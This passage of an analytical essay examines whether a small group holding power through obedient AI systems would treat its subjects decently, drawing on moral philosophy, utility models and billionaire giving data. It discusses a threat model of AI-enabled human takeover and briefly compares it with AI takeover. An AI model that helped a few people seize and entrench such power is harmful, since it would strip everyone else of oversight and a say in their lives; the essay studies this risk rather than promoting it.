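One reply is that people would agree on many of these questions because they share a human nature. Everyone is drawn to some experiences and tries to escape others, so perhaps everyone would come to value the most attractive ones. MacAskill answers that people already value some things they find unpleasant, such as intense exercise, and that some people love sad films. Other commentators expect that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill compares this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is reasonable for a near-best future, which requires agreement on a great deal, but a ruler would need to keep only a little of this goodwill to let his subjects live decently.

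Many people think humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Forethought thinks this is less likely than either broad convergence or almost no convergence. If only a very narrow range of futures is near-best, shared human preferences are too weak to bring everyone to one. Something else, such as the strength of the arguments, would have to do that, and it might bring aliens to the same place. But if a much wider range of futures would be good enough, a shared human nature might be enough to bring people to one.

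### Reflection as a random walk

People agree today about the value of health, wealth and some freedom, but hardly anyone has reflected for very long. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres they will be close together whichever way each one went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction would leave them far apart.

MacAskill gives a simple mathematical model in which each person's view is a point that moves at random on a plane. The point's expected distance from its start grows with the square root of time. The expected distance between two people's views is √2 times as large. A hundred times as much reflection would therefore leave two people's views ten times as far apart on average.

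The model assumes that nothing draws people towards any particular view. If something instead pulls two people's views towards the same point, and pulls harder the further away they are, the typical gap between them stops growing at about *σ*√(2/*k*), where *k* is the strength of the pull and *σ* is the size of the random movements. If each person's views are pulled towards a different point, they end up roughly as far apart as those points are. So the random walk describes reflection well if moral realism is false and human nature exerts little pull, but it doesn't show whether those things are true.

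If the five rulers hear the same arguments from the same AI advisor, their views will often shift in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.75 between these shifts, their views would end up half as far apart as if they had shifted independently, but just as far from where they started. Their agreement would be poor evidence that they had moved towards anything good.

### How close is close enough

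Exact agreement may be unnecessary, depending partly on how bad the future would be if the rulers' values were slightly wrong. Yudkowsky, who calls human value *fragile*, thinks such a future could be worthless. Without our dislike of boredom, the future might consist of a single wonderful experience repeated forever. Without our wish for contact with reality, everyone might live in a pleasant simulation. Without our concern for consciousness, there could be a thriving civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

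Carlsmith looks for an argument behind this idea in *An even deeper atheism*, and the closest one he finds is *extremal Goodhart*. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people try hard to maximise it. Let *U* be the right values and *V* a slightly mistaken version. Familiar options that score well on *V* also score well on *U*. But a ruler with very advanced technology can choose from a far larger set, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen. If *U* and *V* are unrelated across most of that set, the option that scores highest on *V* will be about as good on *U* as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

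Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that run through the same stations before they split and end in different towns. Stealing from the poor is bad under all of these theories. But taken far enough, utilitarianism might imply that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might imply that we should spend all our time singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

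Yudkowsky worries mainly about AI systems with alien values, but Carlsmith points out that the same worry applies to humans. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or life in a simulation, which by Yudkowsky's standards would destroy nearly all value. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering, think in similar ways and even read similar blogs. Yet at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Classical utilitarians might also split into factions with slightly different views of what perfect pleasure is. Each faction would regard the others much as we would regard an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

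Someone who fully accepted that value is fragile would trust nobody else with the future. He could not trust his own future self either, since even a book or indigestion might slightly change his values. Carlsmith describes this position but does not accept it. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live. He also says that anyone who believes in fragility needs to explain when and why *U* and *V* diverge.

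The researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, doubts that the most damaging errors are likely ones. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but computer programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave the nose out. Similarly, a ruler who grew up among people is unlikely to forget that consciousness matters. Carlsmith adds that people might try to avoid conclusions that depend on accidents of how they reflected, though he regards this as a convenient assumption that nobody has defended.

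One reader of the essay objected that if people with different values were such a threat, every birth would be bad news for everyone else, which doesn't seem true of ordinary population growth. The objection is a good one for ordinary life, where people with different values trade with one another and none of them can rearrange the galaxy. As Carlsmith says, we normally rely on checks and balances so that we never have to find out what our neighbours would do as dictators, but with a ruling group we would find out. Even then, slightly wrong values would do little harm if the rulers pursued them in moderation. The danger comes from pursuing them as far as technology allows.

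Forethought argues that someone who cares about the long-term future should mostly act as if values converge, even though he might seem to have a reason to seek power for himself if they don't. It roughly estimates that, if values don't converge, a person who starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold might improve the future by about one part in a million of what he could achieve with all the power. If values do converge, he could probably do more good by helping humanity survive or make better decisions. This argument is sensible for someone with so little power, but it gives no reason to step down to a ruler who already has all the world's power.

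### Ten questions

Suppose a near-best future depends on getting ten questions right. These might include how to treat digital minds, how many people to create, what makes a life go well and how much suffering is acceptable for the sake of more happiness. If the rulers have an 80% chance of answering each question acceptably, and the answers are independent, their chance of getting all ten right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. They would need to be about 93% reliable on each question to have an even chance.

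How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. If every wrong answer removes a fraction *c* of the remaining value, the expected value is (1 − 0.2*c*)^10 of what ten right answers would have given. MacAskill counts a future as "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and as "mostly great" if it has at least 50%. Treating ten right answers as the best feasible future gives these results:

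| Value lost with each wrong answer | Expected value | Chance of a near-best future | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Half | 35% | 11% | 38% |
| A tenth | 82% | 38% | 99.9% |
| A twentieth | 90% | 68% | 100% |

The first row fits the view that value is fragile, but Grace's objection is a reason to think the later rows are more realistic for many errors. Even when a mistake removes only a tenth of the value, the rulers are more likely than not to miss a near-best future.

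The answers would probably not be independent either, because a ruler who reflects badly about one question is likely to reflect badly about others. This correlation makes both the best and the worst futures more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rulers reflect well and get each of ten questions right 98% of the time, and a 50% chance that they reflect badly and get each right 62% of the time. They are still right 80% of the time on average, but their chance of getting all ten right is about 41%, compared with 11% if the answers were independent. Their chance of getting at least half wrong is 16%, compared with about 3%.

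A decent future depends on fewer and easier questions. Perhaps only three of the ten matter: whether to torture people, whether to let them go hungry and whether to give them some say over their lives. If the rulers have a 95% chance of getting each of those right, they have an 86% chance of producing a decent future. If they still have an 80% chance on each of the other seven, they have only an 18% chance of getting all ten right. We could therefore be quite confident that these rulers would treat people decently, yet expect them to miss a near-best future.

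*Better Futures* contains a similar model in which answers can be partly right. The value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the product is 2^−*N* for *N* factors. With five factors, the expected value is about 3% of the maximum, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4%. The model excludes futures worse than nothing, although a ruler could create one by filling the galaxy with suffering.

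MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% for the value of the future is an overall judgement, not a calculation from this model. It rests partly on the hope that a minority with the right values will bargain with everyone else. Five rulers are less likely to include such a minority, so the estimate for a future under their rule should be lower.

The estimate also affects how much value security alone could add. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, removing all extinction risk would add 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%. A ruling group that ended the danger of war and engineered plagues but never improved its values would gain the 2% and miss most of the 72%.

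These percentages come from a scale on which MacAskill gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, roughly the best one in ten thousand, a value of 1. A future worth 10% is then as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. He and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy, free to live as they like and at peace, with very little suffering among animals. If that utopia is worth less than half as much as a best feasible future, a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction would be better than having the utopia for certain.

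Many people would find that very hard to believe. If they are right to reject it, a ruling group could make many mistakes and still achieve most of the possible value. A total utilitarian, who counts every unsettled galaxy as a loss, is more likely to accept the coin toss.

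## Self-interest and impartial concern after reflection

In Plato's *Republic*, a character named Glaucon tells of a shepherd, Gyges, who finds a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines giving such rings to a just man and an unjust man. He predicts that both would take whatever they liked from the market and kill or free whomever they chose, because he thinks people behave justly only when they can't safely do otherwise.

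A ruling group could act unjustly more easily than Gyges, who needed his ring to hide what he did. Glaucon used the story to predict what people would do, but it also raises the question of whether someone with the ring has any reason to be just. A ruler could know every fact about his subjects' suffering, hold no contradictory beliefs, and still ask why he should give their interests any weight alongside his own.

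In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues at length that injustice disorders the soul and makes the tyrant the most miserable of men, partly because he lives in fear. The tyrant is surrounded by people who would like to kill him, has to flatter his own slaves and can't travel as other men do. A ruler with obedient AI systems would have none of these troubles. He might still find that greed and cruelty made him unhappy, and an honest AI could tell him so. But if he treated people well for that reason, he would be doing it for his own sake, and only while it suited him.

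### Sidgwick's tie

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, looked for an argument that would take a clear-headed egoist from caring about himself to caring about everyone. He did not find one, and the 1874 first edition ended with the word "failure".

Two principles seemed to Sidgwick to survive reflection. One is universal benevolence, which holds that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. He thought he could see that he ought to promote everyone's happiness as clearly as he saw any axiom of arithmetic. The other is rational egoism. Each person cares about the quality of their own life in a way that they don't care about the quality of other people's, and Sidgwick thought it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between two people is "real and fundamental". He did not see how to prove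 that this distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate aims.

One argument does work on some egoists. If a ruler claims that his happiness is simply good, so that the universe is better for containing it, someone can reply that a subject's equal happiness would make the universe better by just as much. But the ruler can instead say only that his happiness is the rational aim for him, and that each subject's happiness is the rational aim for that subject. The argument then doesn't apply, because he has made no claim about what makes the universe better.

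Most utilitarians had relied instead on sanctions, the rewards and punishments that make it in a person's interest to treat others well. Sidgwick divided these into the sanctions of law, of society and of conscience, and after examining them closely he doubted that they were always sufficient. A god who rewarded duty would make them sufficient, but Sidgwick found nothing in his moral intuitions to show that such a god exists. The law cannot punish a ruling group, and other people's disapproval cannot deprive it of anything it needs, so the only sanction left is conscience, which is stronger in some people than in others.

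Sidgwick did not conclude that people should abandon morality. In ordinary cases duty and self-interest agree, and people also act from sympathy and education. When the two conflict, he thought reason could not settle the matter, and the outcome would depend on which non-rational impulses were stronger. Such conflicts are rare partly because neighbours, employers and courts can penalise people who do wrong. A ruler who didn't answer to anyone would face more conflicts, unless he had so much that he hardly noticed what he gave away. If Sidgwick was right, two rulers could reflect equally well, and one could become a benefactor while the other kept everything, without either making a mistake.

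### Two arguments from consistency

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) tries to show that egoism is a mistake by comparing it with imprudence. Someone who knows he will have a toothache next month has a reason to see the dentist now, although nothing hurts yet. If he saw no such reason, he would be treating the present as the only real time. Nagel argues that egoists make a similar mistake about people. I am one person among others who are just as real, so if my pain gives me a reason to stop it, I should still see that reason when I describe the situation without saying which person is me. He connects this with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" People usually resent being hurt as well as disliking it, and to resent it is to think that the other person had a reason to stop.

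The weak premise is that a reason must keep its force when someone restates it impersonally. An egoistic ruler can agree that he is one person among billions, that each of them has a reason to pursue his or her own good, and even that his subjects have every reason to overthrow him. He only denies that this gives him a reason to stop. To be consistent he would have to give up resentment, but he would lose little by doing so if nobody could harm him. Nagel later accepted, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that some reasons belong to one person in particular. Nagel still thought that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to end, which would be enough for a decent future if the ruler believed it and acted on it.

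Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* attacks egoism for being partial about people but neutral about times. An egoist should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in a hundred years, but he has no reason to give it up for someone else. Parfit compares this with two rival views:

| View | Favours one person | Favours one time |
|---|---|---|
| Universal benevolence | No | No |
| Rational egoism | Yes | No |
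| Acting on one's present aims | Yes | Yes |

A ruler might ask why he should care about pain that isn't his. Someone who cares only about his own present aims could likewise ask the ruler why he should care now about pain he won't feel for a century. The ruler would like to answer that the pain will be just as bad when it comes, but a defender of benevolence can say the same about a subject's pain.

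This makes egoism look like an unstable compromise, but it doesn't show which view the ruler should adopt instead. If he becomes benevolent, his subjects gain. If he acts on whatever he cares about now, the result depends on whether that is his people's health or a grudge against his brother. He could also remain an egoist and insist that his life is a single thing in a way that two people's lives are not. To assess that reply, we need to know what makes someone the same person over time.

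### Rulers who live for centuries or copy themselves

Parfit thought that only links such as memory, intention and character make someone the same person over time, and that there is no soul or other further fact. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, quotes Parfit's description of how it felt to accept this. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and then the walls disappeared. There was still a difference between his life and other people's, but it was smaller.

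These links weaken with time. After five hundred years, a member of the ruling group might remember almost nothing about how he took power and share few of the aims he had then. If the links were his reason for caring about his future, he has less reason than he supposed to save a galaxy for himself that far ahead. He might decide he may as well save it for a stranger, or he might care only about the next few decades and use up everything he can reach. Parfit's view can therefore weaken a ruler's concern for his distant self without increasing his concern for others.

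Crisp doubts that seeing one's life as only a series of linked experiences must weaken even self-concern. An egoist can accept this view and still hold that reason requires him to make that series go as well as possible, with each part counting equally.

Copying raises another problem for egoism. Suppose a ruler makes a thousand copies of himself, all of whom remember seizing power. He can't be identical to all of them, because they are different people from one another, but each is linked to him about as closely as he will be to himself tomorrow. Egoism requires him to favour himself but doesn't specify whether that includes the copies. If he includes them all, he cares about a large population, but only because its members resemble him, so his subjects are no better off. If the copies filled a galaxy, the people already living who had to make room for them would probably object, but a total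 utilitarian might not, since a trillion happy copies have as much wellbeing as a trillion happy strangers.

A more radical view, which Crisp associates with Buddhism and now finds more plausible than he used to, is that no self lasts through time and there are only moments of consciousness. This damages egoism more than utilitarianism. If there are no selves, we can still say that more wellbeing would make the world better, but it is hard to make sense of something being better for *me*. Crisp thinks we would probably have to give up talk of actions and reasons too. A ruler who accepted this view would lose his argument for selfishness. He could still rank possible worlds, but he could not claim that he ought to bring about the best one.

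### Whether evolution breaks the tie

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that evolution gives us a reason to distrust egoism but not benevolence. As Crisp (2016) explains in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, they consider a moral intuition most reliable if people reach it by careful reflection, careful thinkers agree on it, and nothing suggests that people would have believed it whether or not it was true.

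They think benevolence passes all three. Leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Hinduism and Buddhism arrived at versions of it. Evolution would have favoured people who helped their own children ahead of strangers, so it doesn't explain why anyone would believe in equal concern for all. That belief is better explained by reason, a general ability that helped our ancestors survive and also lets us study the foundations of mathematics. Evolution does explain why people look after themselves, so egoism fails the third test, which breaks the tie in favour of impartiality.

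Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that evolution may well explain why people give priority to themselves and their families, but that rational egoism is the much odder claim that a person has reason to promote only his own good. Pure egoists would probably have done badly in the small, close communities of our ancestors, so evolution may better explain why most people reject egoism. Crisp adds that if egoism is only an extreme form of natural self-concern, benevolence could equally be an extreme form of natural concern for others. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also argues that benevolence is open to this kind of debunking.

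Religious traditions agree on impartial concern less than they appear to. Following the Golden Rule means treating others as you would like them to treat you, which is much less than giving a stranger's happiness exactly the same weight as your own. Crisp points out that the rule even seems to presuppose that people reasonably care about themselves.

Kahane's main objection concerns pain. Benevolence requires a ruler to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what their good is. He would naturally start from the belief that pain is bad for people, but evolution explains that belief more easily than almost any other, because animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, the ruler must stop assuming that his subjects' pain is bad for them. He might end up promoting ascetic contemplation for everyone, since evolution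 explains less of its appeal. If he may instead keep his belief about pain because it still seems obvious after reflection, he may keep his belief in favouring himself on the same grounds.

Anti-realists can escape this problem by saying that pain is bad because of people's attitudes to it, wherever those attitudes came from. But most people's attitudes also favour themselves and their families, so Kahane thinks strict impartiality becomes very hard to defend. The evolutionary argument therefore does little to persuade an egoistic ruler, whichever view of morality is right.

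Crisp has since moved some way towards impartiality for a different reason. In a 2006 book he defended something like Sidgwick's tie. In the 2025 paper he imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings are willing to throw away value for no reason. On the other, they are entirely unselfish and give up their own good for others. The first group seems less rational to Crisp than the second, which suggests that the case for promoting happiness is firmer than the case for favouring oneself.

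His change of mind is some evidence that careful reflection weakens egoism. But he claims only that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce the most happiness, and he allows that loyalty to friends or relatives might outweigh it. He also thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally capable colleagues disagree with them. An AI advisor might discover a better argument. With only the existing arguments, it could tell a selfish ruler that his position was harder to defend than he thought, but not that anyone had refuted it.

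### Why contract arguments lose their hold

Another tradition starts from self-interest and tries to show that it leads to morality. In the version Plato gives Glaucon, people find that suffering injustice harms them more than committing it benefits them. Since most of them can't commit injustice without also suffering it, they agree not to wrong one another. Glaucon adds that a man strong enough to resist such an agreement would be mad to accept it.

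Thomas Hobbes answers a similar challenge in *Leviathan* (1651). His "Foole" claims that justice does not exist and that it is reasonable for a person to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive on his own strength. A known promise-breaker can stay in a society only if its other members misjudge him, and it is foolish to risk your life on other people's mistakes. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) adds that people can partly see one another's characters. Someone disposed to keep fair agreements therefore gets opportunities that someone disposed to cheat misses, even if the second person has not yet cheated anyone.

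A simple inequality shows what these arguments depend on. Let *T* be what a person gains by cheating, *B* the value to him of other people's future cooperation, and *r* the chance that cheating will lose him that cooperation. Cheating is against his interest if *rB* is greater than *T*. For most people *B* is enormous, because it includes nearly everything they eat, wear and live in. For a ruler whose AI systems do all the work, *B* is close to zero, and nobody can exclude him from anything, so *r* is close to zero too. It is then in his interest to break his word even for a trivial gain.

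Hobbes thought that people were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest, by plotting or joining with others. Obedient AI systems would end that equality. Gauthier accepted that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage, and under a ruling group nearly all humans would also fall outside it. The five rulers might still have reasons to keep agreements among themselves, but those agreements need not protect anyone else. The contractualist theories Parfit discussed do protect the weak, but they are meant for people who already want to justify themselves to others.

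David Hume described much the same situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently but no duties of justice toward them, and that they would keep their possessions only by our permission. He thought this was plainly our situation with animals.

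Hume trusted compassion more than Hobbes did, and a ruler with ordinary sympathy might well treat his subjects gently. But Hume also wrote that Europeans' sense of being far superior to the "Indians" had tempted them to think they owed these people no justice, and that they had then thrown off the restraints of humanity as well. The example shows how easily powerful people can decide that others are too far beneath them to have rights. It doesn't settle what a secure ruler would do, because those Europeans still had rivals and wanted land.

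### Between egoism and impartiality

Most people are neither pure egoists nor strictly impartial. Sidgwick thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to other people who depend on us equally. Crisp expects the vast majority of people would disagree with Sidgwick even after proper reflection. If Crisp is right, a typical ruler would probably end up caring most about himself, his family and perhaps his nation, with some concern for everyone else.

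Long life could turn family loyalty into a broad kind of concern. If a ruler and each of his descendants had two children, and relatives never had children together, the thirtieth generation would contain about a billion people after about nine hundred years. A ruler who loved every descendant like his own child would care deeply about all of them. But if his concern halved with each generation, as genetic relatedness does, the whole billion together would matter to him about as much as he matters to himself.

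National loyalty could do more harm. If the nationalist ruler gave his own people twice the weight he gives foreigners, everyone could still live well. But he might give foreigners no weight. They would then be like Hume's creatures, too weak to resist, but without the gentle treatment Hume thought they were owed. Digital minds could be in the same position if he thought that only humans counted. Whether a ruler gives outsiders any weight at all therefore matters much more for a decent future than how strongly he favours his own group.

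The optimist in the 2026 debate expects most people who reflect for long enough to settle on something like a libertarian form of utilitarianism. They would value other people's freedom and wellbeing, and keep a large amount of resources for their own projects. He doesn't think most would become strict utilitarians, despite the arguments from Parfit and Buddhism. He thinks this view follows from drives that most humans share, once people make their values coherent, so his prediction doesn't depend on moral truths.

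One reader objected that the optimist's prediction, that reflection leads to libertarian utilitarianism, was far too specific. The reader argued that most people don't care much about making their values coherent, and that a ruler might be just as content with Confucianism or Christianity. The reader compared the optimist's confidence with that of a Christian who can't imagine anyone going through eternity without trying to worship God. The optimist answered that rulers don't need coherent values to treat people decently, only a little goodwill. That may be true, but it doesn't support the prediction.

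The two halves of the predicted view can also conflict. Libertarians usually want people to be free to use what they own. If the ruler believes he owns every galaxy, his subjects can be free to use only what he gives them, and he could refuse them the rest without violating anyone's property rights. A utilitarian would object if the subjects could put the rest to better use. The prediction doesn't specify which half would take priority, and a ruler would have a selfish reason to favor the libertarian one.

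The share a ruler keeps for himself affects how good the future can be. Suppose value is proportional to the resources spent on everyone's wellbeing, and the ruler's private projects add nothing. If he keeps more than a tenth of everything, he rules out a near-best future, which requires 90% of the possible value. If five rulers each keep a tenth, half is left, and the future can be mostly great only if they use that half perfectly. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the rulers' private projects might have some value, especially if they include happy people. Even if a ruler kept nine tenths of the universe, he could still leave his subjects far richer than anyone alive today.

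## Whether abundance would make a ruler generous

A ruler could stay mostly selfish and still give away nearly everything, because one person can use only so much. If he cares slightly about other people, and there are always more people to help, he will eventually get more satisfaction from spending more on them than on himself. Forethought expects the people who make society's decisions after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, so a ruler might reach that point quickly.

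The argument is easier to check with a utility function, which is a formula for how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences. Let *s* be what the ruler spends on himself and *g* what he spends on others:

*U* = ln(*s*) + *k* · *g*

Each extra unit he spends on himself adds about 1/*s*, which shrinks as *s* grows. Each unit he spends on others adds *k*, however much he has already given. So he spends on himself until 1/*s* equals *k*, at *s* = 1/*k*, and gives away the rest.

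Suppose *k* is one millionth, so that the ruler values the first unit he spends on himself about a million times as much as a unit for others. He keeps a million units and gives away the rest. If he owns ten billion, he keeps 0.01% and other people get 99.99%. The same man would give nothing if he owned only half a million units, so his stinginess before he took power would be poor evidence of what he would do afterwards. This appeals to optimists because the ruler would give more simply by becoming richer, without having to become a better person.

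Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that people often treat others badly because they gain by it, and that a world leader with advanced technology and abundant resources would have less to gain.

One reader commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* calls it more or less a myth that people meet their basic needs and then turn to helping others, because the standard for what they need keeps rising. Two hundred years ago it would have been laughable to call air conditioning a necessity, and Jeff Bezos may now feel that he needs staff to clean his mansion. The commenter suggests that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so people always want more. But the ruler in the example has exactly that kind of appetite and still gives nearly everything away. An endless appetite therefore doesn't rule out generosity, which depends on how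 much he spends on himself before he would rather spend the next unit on others.

He could own less than the amount at which he would start giving. If his utility from his own spending grew with the square root of *s*, he would spend on himself up to 1/(4*k*²), or 250 billion units. He has only ten billion, so he would keep them all, even though *k* is the same and his own spending still brings diminishing returns.

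His concern for others could also fade. Many people want nobody to starve but hardly care whether well-fed strangers get richer. If the second term is *k* · ln(*g*), the ruler gives away the same share of his resources however rich he becomes. If *k* is one millionth, he gives away about 10,000 of his ten billion units. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) says people today spend roughly fixed shares on themselves and on causes they value morally. Even when they learn that some charities do enormous good per dollar, they rarely shift money from themselves to those causes.

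### Selfish wants that keep growing

Some selfish wants may not weaken at all as a person gets more. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Forethought also describes people who would collect galaxies for their own sake, build more and more shrines to themselves, or want more galaxy-sized art than a rival has. One of Davidson's readers imagined himself as a pure power-seeker and said he would send out probes to store all the energy they could reach, so that he could live as long as physics allows.

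If the ruler values each unit spent on copies of himself at *a*, however much he has already spent on them, he compares *a* with *k* once he has covered his ordinary wants. If *a* is even 1% larger, the copies get everything left and strangers get nothing. If it is 1% smaller, strangers get nearly everything. Real people probably don't switch so sharply, but a very rich ruler's choices could depend on a slight difference in what he values.

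Forethought works through a case with $100 trillion to spend. Each person wants ordinary comforts, copies of himself, and a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. The utility function is √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*, where *x*, *y* and *g* are the amounts spent on each, in that order. The table adds the same calculation for five rulers who pool their decisions.

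| Who controls the money | Ordinary comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Five rulers who coordinate | $2,000 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Ten billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Everyone in the table is equally selfish. If ten billion people agree to a tax for the shared good, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of spending on it. A sole ruler has nobody to make that agreement with. Five rulers would get only five dollars of spending for each dollar one of them gave up, so they would fund the shared good only if each valued a dollar spent on it more than a fifth as much as a dollar spent on copies.

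The comparison can favour a single ruler if selfish wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose each person can use only one unit of resources. A single ruler would keep one unit and could give away the rest, whereas ten billion people would keep ten billion units. Forethought is very unsure what people's preferences will be after such a large change, and the result depends on those preferences.

A sole ruler might also become generous if he treats his own choice as evidence of what other rulers choose. A large enough universe may contain many rulers who reason much as he does. If he makes copies of himself, they probably copy themselves too, and he doesn't value their copies. If he creates happy strangers, the other rulers probably do the same, and he values all those strangers a little. In Forethought's example, he would need about five billion such counterparts before creating strangers became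 the better choice by his own values. He would also have to accept a controversial theory of rational choice, under which people should consider what their choices are evidence of as well as what they cause.

### Causes other than other people's welfare

A ruler who runs out of things to buy for himself may spend the rest of his wealth on a cause that does nobody much good. A nationalist might build monuments to his nation, and an environmentalist might forbid anyone to use most of space. Forethought regards vast nature reserves in space as worth nothing, and excessive punishment of wrongdoers as worse than nothing. It would prefer people to spend the resources on themselves, because that has at least some value. By that standard, a ruler with strong ideals could do more damage than one who only wanted to enjoy himself.

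The formula also applies to a ruler who wants some people to suffer. If he values a unit of resources used to hurt them more than a unit used to help anyone, and the desire never fades, he will put nearly all his resources into cruelty. Most hatred probably has a limit, because a ruler with a grudge against a few hundred people can only do so much to them. But cruelty can take few resources, so he could make everyone else rich and still imprison his enemies, using medicine to keep them alive for centuries. Davidson thinks sadism and revenge could outlast the practical reasons for treating people badly, and that people who seize power are more likely than average to have such motives.

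Some of Davidson's readers disagree about how far a ruler's bad wishes would reach. One expects the places the ruler sees every day to be the worst and most of the universe to be fairly good, because few people have strong feelings about other galaxies. Another replies that most people have political beliefs about how everyone should live, and some of these are ugly. The first reader is probably right that personal grudges and vanity would mostly affect places near the ruler, but the second has the better argument about a ruler with an ideology, who could impose it everywhere.

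### What the very rich give

Billionaires can already buy almost anything money can buy, so their giving is a rough test of the argument. Forethought estimates their wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away around $50 billion a year by its estimate, or 6% of that income. *AI boom helps fuel surge in global billionaire wealth, report says* (Boggs, 2026) gives a total of $15.1 trillion for 2025, held by 3,795 people, which would raise the share to 6.6%.

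The $50 billion figure is the less reliable number. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. Forethought assumes that they also give about a quarter of its donations. Because this estimate assumes giving is proportional to wealth, it can't show whether the richest give a larger share. The denominator of the 6% figure also includes income that billionaires reinvest. As a share of what they spend, their giving might be 20% to 50%, and they could still give the reinvested money away later.

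Lifetime totals are lower. The 400 richest Americans have given away 4.4% of their wealth, down from 4.6% in 2025 and 5% in 2024, according to *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026) in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Their combined wealth rose by 21% over the past year. If growing wealth made most people more generous, the share should have risen, but two years is a short time and donations may lag behind gains in share prices. Forbes also leaves out money still in donors' foundations and may miss private gifts.

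Giving varies widely around these averages. More than 40% of the 400 have given less than 1% of their wealth, while the investor George Soros has given 74% and Warren Buffett 33.5%. Buffett has promised more than 99%. So the argument may describe some very rich people well, but the members of a ruling group might not be among them.

The Giving Pledge, which Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded in 2010, asks the very rich to promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2025) examines the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. Thirty-two are still billionaires, and their combined wealth has grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. That is about 9% a year before inflation, so to keep their wealth from growing they would have had to give away roughly another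 9% of it each year. Only one living couple among the original signers, Laura and John Arnold, has given away half. Of the 22 American signers who have died, eight gave away at least half, though some of the other estates are still unsettled.

Billionaires who have pledged to give away their wealth can still keep that promise in their wills. Bequests made up $62 billion of the $617 billion that Americans gave in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). A ruler who never aged could put off such giving forever without deciding against it.

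Some of the signers' reasons for giving would also be weaker for a ruler. Collins and colleagues cite a study of the letters in which signers explained themselves. The most common reason was gratitude to society and to their upbringing. They also wanted to spare their children the harm of inheriting too much, and some had no better use for the money. This last reason is the abundance argument, and it would apply even more strongly to a ruler. But he would have no inheritance to worry about if he never died, and he might feel little gratitude to a society he had taken over.

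Some other differences between billionaires and rulers suggest that rulers would give more, and others suggest they would give less. Billionaires have competitors, and selling shares to fund a charity can make them lose control of a company. A secure ruler can give without either worry. But American donors also win praise, and Collins and colleagues estimate that tax savings could cover up to 74% of the cost of the largest gifts. A ruler pays no tax and doesn't need anyone's good opinion. Billionaires may also have cared more about money than most people do, even before they were rich. Lottery winners would be a fairer sample of humanity because they are picked by chance. But members of a ruling group probably worked hard to get there, so billionaires may be the closer comparison.

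Even a ruler who gave away only 6% could make his subjects extremely rich. If the world had a million times the $100 trillion in Forethought's example, 6% shared among ten billion people would come to $600 million each. That is plenty for material comfort but far short of what a near-best future would need.

### Sharing wealth and sharing control

A decent future also requires that people have some say over their own lives, and abundance does much less to secure that. A ruler can give away a trillion dollars and be richer than before by the end of the year, because his resources grow. But if his subjects gain a veto over his laws, he can no longer pass the laws they reject, however much his wealth grows. Forethought describes people as liking several things, including their own power, and wanting more of each, and being rich does not make a ruler who likes power more willing to give it up.

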